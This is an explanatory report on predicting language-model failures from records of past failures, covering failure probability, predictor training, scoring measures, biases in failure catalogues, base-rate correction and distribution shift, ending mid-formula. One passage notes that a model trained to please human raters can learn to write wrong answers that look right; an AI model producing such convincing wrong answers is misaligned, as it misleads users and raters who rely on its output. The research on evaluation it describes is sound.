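# Predicting whether a new prompt will make a language model fail, from records of past failures

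## What is predicted, from what data, and how the prediction is scored

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. A given model tends to answer some kinds of questions badly more often than others, so its past failures can help predict new ones. A researcher records how the model did on a large batch of prompts, trains a second, much smaller model on that record, and uses the smaller model to estimate how likely a bad answer is on a prompt the first model has not yet answered. With a good estimate, an operator can decline a risky prompt or send it to a stronger model or a person. A tester with a limited budget can start with the prompts most likely to get bad answers.

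*100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) traces the idea to a 2022 proposal by Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, who called the second model an "assessor". Others call it a "rejector" or "success probe". This report uses "predictor", the plainest word, for all of them, and calls the language model whose failures they predict the "target model".

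### Failure probability

A failure is an output that breaks a stated criterion, such as a wrong answer to a sum or usable instructions for a crime. The judge that applies the criterion can be a person, another language model, or a rule that compares the output with an answer key.

Language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce a good answer now and a bad one a minute later. What belongs to the prompt is therefore a probability. Write $M$ for the target model, $s$ for its settings and $J$ for the judge, which returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure probability of prompt $x$ is

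$$p(x) = \Pr[J(x, Y) = 1], \quad Y \sim M_s(x),$$

the chance that one answer $Y$, drawn from the model under those settings, fails. The short notation $p(x)$ hides $M$, $s$ and $J$, and it is easy to slip into treating the number as a property of the prompt. It isn't one, as some measurements make clear.

How often a model fails depends partly on its settings. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) drew 100 answers per prompt at several temperatures (temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of words). The effect was modest, with about 5.5% of answers failing at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. The system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places ahead of the user's text, can matter far more. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and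 Broadwater (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, five times each. Adding a short safety instruction reduced the number of failures from 93 to 10 out of 1,565 answers. The amount of reasoning a model does before it answers also affects how often it fails. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics problems at three reasoning levels, taking the majority of five answers each time. Its success rate rose from 86.6% at the lowest level to 92.0% at the highest.

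The measured failure rate also depends on which model judges the answers. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave two judge models the same rubric and the same 35,005 answers to harmful requests. Llama 3.1 70B counted 1,955 answers as full compliance, and Claude 3.5 Haiku counted 2,915. The two agreed on 89.1% of answers, but switching from the first judge to the second raises the failure rate from 5.6% to 8.3%. How much judges differ depends on the subject too. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that model judges are poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence.

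In practice, "the same model under the same settings" is an approximation, though usually a tolerable one. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most likely next word, so $p(x)$ should be exactly 0 or 1. But when Larsen ran each request five times at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B returned five identical texts for 73.4% of prompts and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%, probably because of rounding differences in the graphics chips. Broadwater and Broadwater used a commercial host and could not record which revision of each model it was serving.

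### Building a predictor

Prediction starts from a failure dataset, which pairs prompts with records of whether the target model failed on them. The dataset must also include successes, because a classifier trained only on failures can't learn to distinguish the two. Researchers mostly start from existing benchmarks. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) uses 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, with the results of 41 models. Broadwater and Broadwater used all 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, which tests models against risk categories drawn from regulations and company policies.

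Next, the researcher samples answers to each prompt from the target model. The number of answers per prompt depends mostly on cost. Lugoloobi and colleagues, for example, drew 50 from their smaller models and five from GPT-OSS-20B.

Each answer is then labelled as a failure or not. For mathematics, a short program can extract the final answer and compare it with the key. Safety needs a judge, with a rubric that defines what counts as a failure. In the AIR-Bench study, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, chose among five labels, three of which counted as failures: harmful content, an inadequate refusal, and garbled but harmful text. Pure gibberish did not count as a failure. One of the two authors then scored 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels, and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. Of the answers the judge had flagged, the human also marked 81% as failures, and the judge had flagged 76%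 of the failures the human marked. The human marked 96 of the 200 answers in this sample as failures, but in the full data the judge flagged only 7.5% of answers from Qwen and 0.63% from the second model, Gemma 3n E4B. Wrongly flagged answers usually make up a larger share of all flagged answers when true failures are rarer, so the 81% may be optimistic for the data that trained the predictor.

A classifier takes numbers as input, so the prompt must first be converted into a list of numbers, called features. The most common choice is an embedding, a vector that a separate language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Broadwater and Broadwater used an embedding of 1,024 numbers and added 35 simple measurements of the text, such as its length, readability and number of negations. Lugoloobi and colleagues instead used a probe, a small classifier that takes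 as input the target model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. This requires the target model to process the prompt, but not to generate any text.

The choice of features sets a ceiling on what any classifier can learn. If $z$ stands for the features of a prompt, the best possible predictor returns

$$m(z) = E[\,p(x) \mid z\,],$$

the average failure probability of all prompts that share those features. Two prompts with the same features get the same score even if one of them fails half the time and the other never.

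Fitting means adjusting the classifier $g$ until its outputs match the records as closely as possible. The usual measure of mismatch is the log loss, $-[y \log g(z) + (1-y)\log(1-g(z))]$ for an answer with label $y$, which is large for confident mistakes. Logistic regression is a simple classifier that converts a weighted sum of the features into a number between 0 and 1. XGBoost, a popular alternative, adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors made by the earlier ones. The AIR-Bench study used 120 trees of at most three levels. Each prompt entered the training data five times, once per answer, so a prompt with two failures in five pulled the score for its features towards 0.4.

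Some records must be held out of training, or the test measures only memorization. Broadwater and Broadwater split their prompts into five parts, trained a classifier on four and scored the fifth, and rotated until every prompt had a score from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. AIR-Bench has 314 underlying intents, with about 18 prompts each, and they kept all prompts with the same intent in the same part. A random split would have put prompts very similar to nearly every test prompt into the training data.

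The classifier's probability estimates may be too high or too low. Calibration corrects them using records set aside for the purpose. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw score by a constant before converting it to a probability. This constant is different from the sampling temperature, though the algebra is similar. A constant greater than 1 moves overconfident estimates towards 0.5 without changing the ranking of the prompts. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) applies temperature scaling to a critic model trained on 7,636 steps from AI agent runs. If failures were deliberately over-represented in the dataset, the estimates also need correcting for the base rate, which is the share of all generations that fail in the population of interest. Broadwater and Broadwater skipped calibration because they needed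 only a ranking.

After that, each prediction takes little compute. When a new prompt arrives, the program calculates its features, and the classifier returns a number before the target model generates any text.

A predictor assesses a prompt before the model answers, while a filter or verifier inspects the answer afterwards. Pacchiardi and colleagues' *PredictaBoard* lets predictors use the target model's activations on the prompt but never its output. One reason they give is that rejecting a prompt in advance saves the cost of generating a bad answer. Another is that a model trained to please human raters can learn to write wrong answers that look right, and a classifier that never sees the answer can't be misled by it. But a predictor has less information than a verifier. For a prompt with $p(x) = 0.3$, even a perfect predictor can only report a 30% chance of failure, while a good verifier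 can identify which three of ten answers are bad. An operator can use both a predictor and a verifier.

### What a few clean samples reveal

The labels used to train a predictor are noisy even with a flawless judge, because a small failure probability is hard to estimate from a few answers. If samples are independent and conditions don't change, a prompt with failure probability $p$ passes $N$ samples in a row with probability $(1-p)^N$. When $p = 0.02$, the prompt has about a 90% chance ($0.98^5$) of passing all of five samples and looking safe. Its chance of passing all of 150 samples is about 5% ($0.98^{150}$).

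| Failure probability | Chance of no failure in 5 samples | Chance of no failure in 150 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 86% |
| 0.5% | 97.5% | 47% |
| 2% | 90% | 5% |
| 10% | 59% | practically 0 |

At the 95% confidence level, five answers in a row without a failure rule out only failure probabilities above 45%. Lowering that bound to 2% takes about 150 such answers.

This problem affects a predictor less than it affects a list of tested prompts, because a predictor pools results from similar prompts. Suppose 1,000 similar prompts each have a failure probability of $p = 0.02$, and the model answers each one five times. About 96 prompts will show a failure, and it would be wrong to label the other 904 safe. But the 5,000 answers will contain about 100 failures, so a classifier that treats the prompts alike will estimate a risk near 2% for each. This works only if prompts with similar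 features also have similar risk, which has to be tested on data.

Errors by the judge don't average out in the same way. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of good answers. If the errors are independent, a prompt that never truly fails has a 78% chance of collecting at least one false failure in 150 samples, so taking more samples turns up more judging mistakes along with more rare failures. An error rate of 1% is plausible. Larsen found that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave different labels to character-for-character identical answers in 0.44% of pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B.

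### Scoring the predictions

A good predictor ranks risky prompts above safe ones and accurately estimates how likely the model is to fail on each. These abilities are separate, and no single score measures both well.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) computes it directly, as the share of all pairs of one failed and one correct answer that are in the right order. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on their values. Pacchiardi and colleagues give an extreme example in the 2024 paper, in which a classifier that assigns 0.51 to every case of one class and 0.49 to every case of the other has a perfect AUROC even though its probabilities are useless.

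Lift also concerns order, but only at the top of the list. It is the failure rate among the prompts the predictor selects, divided by the failure rate in a random group of the same size. Lift is highest when every selected prompt fails, so its maximum is 6.25 if 16% of all prompts fail and 100 if 1% fail. This makes lifts hard to compare between populations with different base rates.

A predictor is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed failure rates, so about 10% of the prompts it rates at 10% should fail. Researchers measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins, find the gap between the average prediction and the observed failure rate in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases. Checking low probabilities takes a lot of data, because 1,000 answers to prompts rated at 0.1% should include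 only one failure on average.

The Brier score mixes order and size. With $\hat p_i$ for the predicted failure probability and $y_i$ for the outcome (1 for failure) in $n$ cases, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2,$$

the mean squared error, and lower is better. Its weakness shows up when failures are rare. Let 1% of answers fail and let the predictor output 1% for everything. In 99% of cases the squared error is $0.01^2 = 0.0001$, in the remaining 1% it is $0.99^2 = 0.9801$, and the average is 0.0099. On a scale where 0 is perfect that looks superb, and the predictor separates nothing. In general a constant prediction equal to the base rate $q$ scores $q(1-q)$, so at a 50% failure rate the same empty strategy would score 0.25.

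This invented example compares the measures on 10,000 prompts, with one answer to each and 100 failures. One predictor outputs 1% for every prompt. A better one flags 1,070 prompts, which include 80 of the failures, and outputs the true failure rate of each group, 7.5% for the flagged prompts and 0.2% for the rest. A third flags the same prompts but outputs 51% for them and 49% for the rest.

| Predictor | AUROC | Lift of the top group | Brier score | Calibrated? |
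|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 0.50 | 1 (no group stands out) | 0.0099 | yes |
| Two groups, true rates | 0.85 | 7.5 | 0.0094 | yes |
| Same groups, 51% and 49% | 0.85 | 7.5 | 0.242 | no |

The rather good predictor's Brier score is only 0.0005 better than the worthless one's. The good predictor also still flags more than 12 successes for every failure it catches, which its AUROC of 0.85 does not suggest. One remedy for the small difference in Brier scores is Winkler's score, which *PredictaBoard* uses. It rescales the Brier score so that a constant guess at the base rate gets 0 and a perfect predictor gets 1, whatever the base rate.

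The right measure depends on how the predictions will be used. A tester who can run 150 samples on only a tenth of the prompts needs to know which prompts are most likely to fail, so AUROC and lift are enough. Broadwater and Broadwater say that their scores serve this purpose and are not calibrated estimates of individual probabilities. Someone who has to state how many failures to expect next month, or whether a class of prompts stays under one failure in a thousand, needs calibration, which a high AUROC does not guarantee. In practice, good ranking and good calibration do not always occur together. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), language models from three families estimated their own chance of success on 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but some ranked the tasks better than others, with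 most Claude models having a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

To decide which prompts to refuse or reroute, an operator needs a cut-off on the predictor's scores. Pacchiardi and colleagues evaluate a predictor for this use by the share of prompts the system can accept while its error rate on them stays below 5%, 10% or 20%. The operator can find a cut-off by testing different values on past records, even if the scores are badly calibrated. The cut-off then holds as long as new prompts resemble the old ones.

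### What "new" can mean

The new prompts that differ least from the training records are those from the same source. To test a predictor on such prompts, a researcher shuffles all the records and sets some aside. Pacchiardi and colleagues did this in 2024 with 37,529 questions from 22 reasoning datasets, setting aside 11,259 for the test. The AIR-Bench study used a stricter split that kept all prompts with the same intent together, so the predictor was tested on requests with unfamiliar aims. But the prompts still came from one benchmark with one style of writing, so Broadwater and Broadwater make no claims about new domains or production traffic.

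A prompt can also come from a source or a task that the records don't cover. To test a predictor on such prompts, researchers hold out entire datasets. The 2024 study removed every arithmetic dataset from training and tested on those alone, then did the same for causal reasoning and other groups. *PredictaBoard* trains predictors on MMLU-Pro and tests them on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 5,761 difficult reasoning problems. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions under which the training records were collected and those in which the predictor is used.

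Finally, the target model may change because its developer releases a new version or because someone edits the system prompt, as the fall from 93 failures to 10 illustrates. The old labels then describe the $p(x)$ of the previous system, so even the prompts in the training records count as new. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that providers such as OpenAI retire old versions as they release new ones, so anyone who wants a predictor for the current model has to keep collecting new records. To reduce the number of new records needed, they trained one predictor on the results of many earlier models and described each new model to it by its results on 100 reference questions. They trained on eight earlier OpenAI models, none of them a GPT-4, and tested on four versions of GPT-4.

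## What catalogues of past failures record, and what they lack

People catalogue a language model's failures mostly to warn others, get a bug fixed or understand a weakness, and rarely to train a predictor. They therefore record the bad answers and leave out the good ones. Their catalogues serve their usual purposes well, but don't contain enough information to estimate how likely a new prompt is to fail.

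### Kinds of catalogue and their uses

An incident database collects cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The best known is the AI Incident Database, a public archive whose editors work mostly from news reports. One entry concerns two New York lawyers who filed a court brief in 2023 with precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Such an entry records the system involved, the people harmed and what happened. It often lacks the exact prompt, settings and model version that an engineer would need to rerun the case, but it still serves as a warning to other users.

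Bug reports contain more technical detail. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from all 5,302 issues that users had posted on the official GitHub pages of three families of open models, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. (Programmers use GitHub to share code and report faults in it.) A keyword search and two rounds of reading left 705 confirmed failures, which two annotators labelled by symptom and cause. The program crashed in 431 cases, froze in 19 and ran unusably slowly in 16. Only 225 reports, under a third, concerned bad text such as gibberish or endless repetition, which is what this report means by "failure".

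Yu and colleagues count 239 cases in which the software ran but did the wrong thing, and they trace 139 of them to the user's installation or configuration. The same prompts would probably have worked on a properly installed copy, so a predictor that reads only the prompt could not have predicted these failures. The collection is still useful for diagnosis. Incompatible software caused 35% of the crashes, so it is the first thing to check after a crash. If the model runs but writes nonsense, the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model processes, is also worth checking, because tokenizer faults explain 17% of the wrong-behaviour cases but only 2% of the crashes.

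A taxonomy sorts failures into named types. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), sorts them along two axes. The first is the kind of reasoning, which can be intuitive, formal, or about the physical world. The second is the kind of failure: fundamental failures, which come from how developers build and train the models; weaknesses in a particular application; and robustness problems, where a trivial change to the question changes the answer. The "reversal curse", for example, is a fundamental failure of formal reasoning in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't infer that B is A.

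Names for types of failure give researchers a shared vocabulary, so two groups can tell whether they have found the same weakness. They are less useful for sorting new prompts. The types overlap (the survey lists cognitive biases under both fundamental and robustness failures), and whether a failure is fundamental depends on its cause inside the model, which nobody can determine from a prompt. Entries also go out of date. GPT-3 mostly failed tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, while GPT-4o and o1-mini solved many of the standard ones. Small changes to the tests could still make the newer models fail. Song and colleagues therefore want permanent benchmarks that keep old hard cases and add new ones. Programmers call this regression testing. After every change to a program, they rerun the cases that once failed.

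Software can also search for failures and group them without a human reader. The system that Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *PROBELLM* starts from benchmark questions and grows a tree of new ones. At each step it either moves to a new topic or writes a variant of an existing question. A second language model, equipped with web search and a Python interpreter, writes the question and a reference answer. The target model then answers, and a judge model compares the two. To choose which branch $v$ below a question $u$ to extend, the program takes the one with the highest value of

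$$\hat p(v) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}},$$

where $\hat p(v)$ is the share of earlier questions from that branch that the model failed, $N$ counts how often the search has visited a question, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term favours branches that have produced failures. The second favours branches that the search has hardly tried.

Next, a language model describes what went wrong in each failure, and the program computes an embedding of the question together with that description. A clustering algorithm then groups failures with similar embeddings. To label each group, a language model compares failures from the group's centre with failures from its edge, each paired with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, this produced 19 groups, compared with four when the failures came from existing benchmarks. Between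 32% and 51% of cases fitted no group, depending on the model.

The groups are useful for repairing models. Huang and colleagues trained two models on a mix of discovered failures and correctly answered questions. Both models improved on failure-prone questions, with most of the gain coming from the first 150 to 200 examples, and their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. But the failure-prone test questions came from the same search as the training failures, so the improvement may not extend to failures that the search missed.

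These groups are hard to use for prediction because the embedding includes a description of the error, which doesn't exist until the model has answered. Before then, a program can only guess a new prompt's group from the question alone.

### Why a list of failures gives no probability

Let $F$ stand for a failure and $z$ for some feature of the prompt, for instance that it asks for arithmetic. A predictor has to estimate $\Pr(F \mid z)$, the chance of failure given that feature. By Bayes' rule,

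$$\Pr(F \mid z) = \frac{\Pr(z \mid F)\,\Pr(F)}{\Pr(z)}.$$

At best, a catalogue supplies $\Pr(z \mid F)$, the share of failures that involve arithmetic. If that share is 30%, an arithmetic prompt is no riskier than average when arithmetic also makes up 30% of all prompts, but ten times as risky as average when it makes up only 3%. The list of failures is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires records that include the successes.

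To convert "ten times the average" into a probability, we need the average failure rate, $\Pr(F)$. We can't calculate that rate without the number of attempts, because seven hundred failures could come from 7,000 answers or from 7 billion.

The calculation also assumes that every failure has the same chance of entering the catalogue, which is rarely true. Suppose a model produces garbled answers and wrong dates equally often, but users report one garbled answer in ten and only one wrong date in 1,000, because they seldom notice that a date is wrong. The catalogue will contain 100 garbled answers for every wrong date. Correcting this distortion requires knowing both reporting rates.

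The GitHub collection shows how large such effects can be. It contains 449 failures for Qwen, 170 for Llama and 86 for DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's pages had almost five times as many stars (bookmarks that roughly indicate popularity) as Qwen's. Yu and colleagues attribute the differences to community size, release dates and popularity, which seems right. They are less cautious when they take a 68% drop in reports from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a sign that the software had matured. It may have, but reports would also fall if fewer people used the newer model or if they asked for help elsewhere, and we can't tell without a count of users.

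Researchers' choices also distort the record. According to Song and colleagues, work on reasoning failures typically starts with a simple test that reveals a glaring mistake, and larger studies follow. They acknowledge that the literature, and therefore their survey, may over-represent some types of failure.

An automatic search keeps the successes and counts every attempt, but its error rates depend on the search as much as on the model, because it picks questions that are likely to cause failures. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31% of them and GPT-5.2 failed 32%. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote them, the figures were 56% and 46%, which reversed the order of the two models. Huang and colleagues read the higher rates as evidence that the search had exposed more severe weaknesses. Wrong reference answers would also raise the rates, and an older model like Llama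 3.3 may produce more of them. Neither of Gemini's rates measures how often it fails on questions from its actual users.

A list of failures can still be used to estimate how likely each cause is once a failure has been reported. The 35% for incompatible software is an estimate of the chance that it caused a crash, given that a user reported the crash. Support engineers need this estimate, and it requires no data on successful runs, but it does depend on which users report crashes.

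### Correcting for an artificial mix of failures and successes

The obvious remedy is to collect some successes and train a classifier on both. Researchers often use equal numbers of each, because a random sample may contain too few failures to learn from. The classifier's probabilities are then based on a 50% failure rate rather than the model's actual rate.

Suppose a pattern occurs in 90 of 1,000 failed prompts and 10 of 1,000 successful ones. Of the 100 training prompts with the pattern, 90 failed, so a well-fitted classifier gives them a 90% chance of failure. If the same language model then answers 100,000 real prompts and fails on 1% of them, there are 1,000 failures and 99,000 successes. With the pattern occurring at the same rates as before, it appears in 90 of the failures and 990 of the successes, so only 8.3% of the 1,080 prompts with the pattern fail.

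The general correction works with odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Let $q_{\text{train}}$ and $q_{\text{real}}$ be the base rates in the training set and in deployment, and $\hat p_{\text{train}}$ the classifier's score. The corrected estimate $\hat p_{\text{real}}$ satisfies

$$\frac{\hat p_{\text{real}}}{1-\hat p_{\text{real}}} = \frac{\hat p_{\text{train}}}{1-\hat p_{\text{train}}} \times \frac{q_{\text{real}}/(1-q_{\text{real}})}{q_{\text{train}}/(1-q_{\text{train}})}.$$

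A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. In a half-and-half training set the base-rate odds are 1, and in deployment they are $0.01/0.99 = 1/99$, so the corrected odds are $9/99$, or about 0.091. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 8.3% again. At a true base rate of 1 in 1,000, the corrected odds are $9/999$ and the probability is 0.89%.

| Score from a half-and-half training set | Corrected, base rate 1% | Corrected, base rate 0.1% |
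|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 0.89% |
| 99% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 50% |

The correction doesn't change the order of the prompts, so a tester who only needs a ranking can skip it. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, most prompts with an uncorrected score above 90% would not make the model fail, so an operator who blocks them all would be wrong to assume that nine in ten would have failed.

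Adjusting the odds assumes that failures look the same in training and in deployment, and that successes do too. Formally, $\Pr(z \mid F)$ and $\Pr(z \mid \text{success})$ must stay the same, and only the proportions of failures and successes may differ. Other kinds of shift need other remedies. This assumption is hard to satisfy with catalogues. If the failures come from GitHub reports and the successes from everyday chats, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly by detecting error messages and code. It has then learned to recognize where each prompt came from, and adjusting the odds can't fix that. It is safest to take successes from the same source as the failures, with the same kind of users and the same judge.

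The correction also needs the deployment base rate, the share of real prompts that make the model fail, which a catalogue doesn't contain. An operator has to measure it on a random sample of real prompts, for instance by replaying past conversations. Any error in this rate carries over almost in full to the corrected score. If the operator assumes 1% when the true rate is 0.1%, the correction turns a score of 90% into 8.3% instead of 0.89%.

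### Whether people can use described failure patterns

A catalogue might still help if its readers learned to foresee failures themselves. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) taught people about patterns in GPT-3.5 Turbo's mistakes on MMLU, the older exam on which MMLU-Pro is based, but the lessons did not improve people's accuracy when they answered questions with the model's help. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined the method's parts to find out why.

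They first asked whether there were any patterns worth teaching. For a group of questions such as "virology", they defined coverage as the group's share of all the model's errors, and the error ratio as the group's wrong answers divided by its right ones. Coverage can be calculated from a list of failures alone, but the error ratio, which is the odds of failure within the group, also requires a record of successes. They required an error ratio of at least 0.5, so at least one in three of the group's answers had to be wrong.

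In MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 mathematics problems grouped by 49 school standards, five groups cleared the threshold for GPT-3.5 Turbo and together covered 37.6% of its errors. Only one group cleared it for the stronger GPT-4o. That group covered 11.2% of the model's errors, so a person who knew the pattern would still not foresee almost nine in ten of them.

The next test was whether software could find and describe these known patterns. A judge model rated how well each description matched the known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The simplest method, which gave GPT-4o all of the failures and asked what they had in common, scored between 2.9 and 4.5 on seven combinations of model and dataset. The clustering method from the 2023 experiment never scored above 3.25, and Stringham and colleagues note that descriptions rated 3 often omit key aspects. The method's description for abstract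 algebra, for example, referred to "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which covers much more than algebra. A method that compared failures with successes did worse than the simplest one in six of the seven combinations. Successes may still be useful, because the score measures only whether a method recovers the known patterns and doesn't penalize additional descriptions that fit successes equally well.

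Finally, they repeated the lessons with a different measure, because accuracy on the exam doesn't measure what someone has learned if they rightly distrust the model on a question but still don't know the answer. The 20 participants, doctoral students in language technology and their friends, said for each of 20 questions whether they would use the AI, would not, or were uncertain. After lessons based on the descriptions from 2023, they judged the same questions again, and 18 of them improved. The average gain was large compared with the variation between people (Cohen's $d$ of 0.88, $p = 0.0009$). It was 20 percentage points among those without graduate training in computer science and 11 among those with it.

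The evidence is weaker than the $p$-value suggests. The study describes no control group, so some of the gain may come from seeing the questions a second time. Part of the gain also came from the study's design. Some questions matched none of the taught patterns, and the expected response to them was apparently "uncertain". Accuracy on these questions rose from 0 to 63%, but nobody could have known before the lessons which patterns the course would cover.

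Accuracy rose in ten subjects, including elementary mathematics, where it went from 60% to 92%, and fell in four. The largest drop was in moral scenarios, from 64% to 12%. Participants had learned from the lessons that the model does well on sociology, and they seem to have counted moral questions as sociology. They predicted failure on these questions 16 times before the lessons and three times afterwards. Even with an accurate description of a pattern, people must decide whether a new question fits it, and they often decide wrongly.

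### Severe failures seen once

One clear advantage of catalogues over classifiers is that they can work from a single case. If only one of 10,000 records contains a disastrous answer, the data cannot show whether the prompt's topic, length, language or any of its hundreds of other features mattered. A classifier can either memorize the case or ignore it. The failure rate is also uncertain, since one failure in 10,000 randomly chosen answers is compatible, at the 95% level, with true rates from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. A label of 0 or 1 also does not distinguish a disaster from a minor mistake.

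A person who reads the report can use knowledge that isn't in the data. The lawyers' brief alone showed that ChatGPT could invent a precedent and present it as real. A law firm could respond by checking every citation, without an estimate of how often the model does this, because checking takes little effort and the harm is serious. A reader might also guess that the model could invent medical references, although the entry includes no medical case.

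If the entry does include the prompt, an engineer can run it and reworded variants many times on each new version of the model. The model will fail on some variants and succeed on others. These results come from one source and are graded by one judge, and they are enough to start training a predictor for that kind of prompt.

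## What theory says about carrying predictions to new prompts

A predictor is trained on old records, but its users care about new prompts. Mathematics can show what must stay the same for the predictions to hold, and how much an operator can find out before grading any new answers. Mathematics alone can't determine how well a particular predictor will do on new prompts.

This section uses one example throughout. A model receives short questions and long tasks, and it fails on 2% of the short questions and 30% of the long tasks. The operator has records of 10,000 prompts with one answer each. The model failed on 180 of the 9,000 short questions and 300 of the 1,000 long tasks, so 4.8% of all answers were failures.

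### Kinds of shift

If long tasks grow to half of all prompts and each kind of prompt still fails as often as before, the overall failure rate rises to 16%, because $0.5 \times 0.02 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.16$. Statisticians call this covariate shift (a covariate is an input feature). The mix of prompts changes, while the chance of failure for any given prompt stays the same.

In label shift, the failure rate changes, but the mix of prompts among failures and among successes stays the same. The odds correction for half-and-half training sets assumes label shift, which is reasonable there because the researcher picked the records by outcome. The assumption can also hold in medicine, where an epidemic increases the number of sick patients without changing their symptoms. But it is usually a poor description of real traffic, because a failed answer doesn't cause its prompt the way a disease causes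 its symptoms.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between prompt and failure. It can happen when someone updates the model, edits the system prompt, or replaces the judge. The table shows a hypothetical model update that lowers the failure rates to 1% and 20%.

| Situation | Share of long tasks | Short questions that fail | Long tasks that fail | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
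| Old records | 10% | 2% | 30% | 4.8% |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 2% | 30% | 16% |
| Label shift | 50% | 58% | 97% | 77% |
| Updated model and new mix | 50% | 1% | 20% | 10.5% |

The label-shift figures follow from the assumption, though they look absurd. Long tasks make up 62.5% of the old failures and 7.4% of the old successes. Label shift assumes that these two percentages stay fixed, so long tasks can make up half of all prompts only if 77% of answers fail. Half of the incoming prompts are long in each of the last three rows, so an operator who looks only at the prompts can't tell those rows apart.

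### Reweighting the old records

Under covariate shift, the operator can calculate the new failure rate without grading a single new answer. Each old record gets a weight, the share of its kind among new prompts divided by its share among old ones. Short questions get $50/90 \approx 0.56$ and long tasks get $50/10 = 5$. The 180 failures on short questions then count as 100, and the 300 on long tasks count as 1,500. That makes 1,600 in 10,000, or 16% again. In general, with $z$ for the features of a prompt and $Y$ for the outcome (1 for failure),

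$$E_{\text{new}}[Y] = E_{\text{old}}[\,w(z)\,Y\,], \quad w(z) = \frac{\Pr_{\text{new}}(z)}{\Pr_{\text{old}}(z)}.$$

This method, called importance weighting, makes the estimate less precise because a few heavily weighted records account for much of the result. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of records as $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which is 3,600 here instead of 10,000.

Counting shares gives the weights when there are two kinds of prompt, but not when each prompt is represented by an embedding of a thousand numbers. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) instead train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives an input probability $c$ of being new, the input's weight is proportional to $c/(1-c)$. When they used random forests (averages of many decision trees) as the classifier, about 2%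 of inputs got $c = 1$ and therefore an infinite weight, so they capped $c$ at 0.99.

An infinite weight means that no old record resembles the new prompt. Suppose 20% of traffic is now in a language that never appears in the records, while the other 80% keeps the half-and-half mix. The familiar prompts contribute $0.8 \times 16\% = 12.8$ percentage points to the overall failure rate. The unfamiliar ones could contribute from 0 to 20 points, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 12.8% to 32.8%. More old records won't narrow this range. The predictor will still output an estimate for each unfamiliar prompt, perhaps 2% if the prompt is short, but the records contain no evidence for that estimate.

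Covariate shift holds automatically for full prompts, because the failure probability $p(x)$ of a given text can't change while the model, its settings and the judge stay fixed. But full prompts rarely repeat, so there are no past records of the same prompt to reweight. Coarser features such as "long" do repeat, but their relation to failure can change even when no prompt becomes riskier. For example, half of the old long tasks might have been summaries that failed 10% of the time, and half proofs that failed 50% of the time. If the new long tasks are all proofs, the failure rate for long tasks rises from 30% to 50%, and the overall rate is 26% instead of the 16% that reweighting predicts.

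### A bound on the error for new prompts

The best-known theoretical result on such changes is a bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for classifiers that answer yes or no. A predictor becomes one when the operator picks a cut-off and flags every prompt above it. Let $h$ be a classifier from some set $H$ of candidates, such as all linear classifiers, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h)$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h)$ be the shares of old and new prompts that it gets wrong. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

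$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \le \varepsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d + 4\sqrt{\frac{2D\log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}} + \lambda.$$

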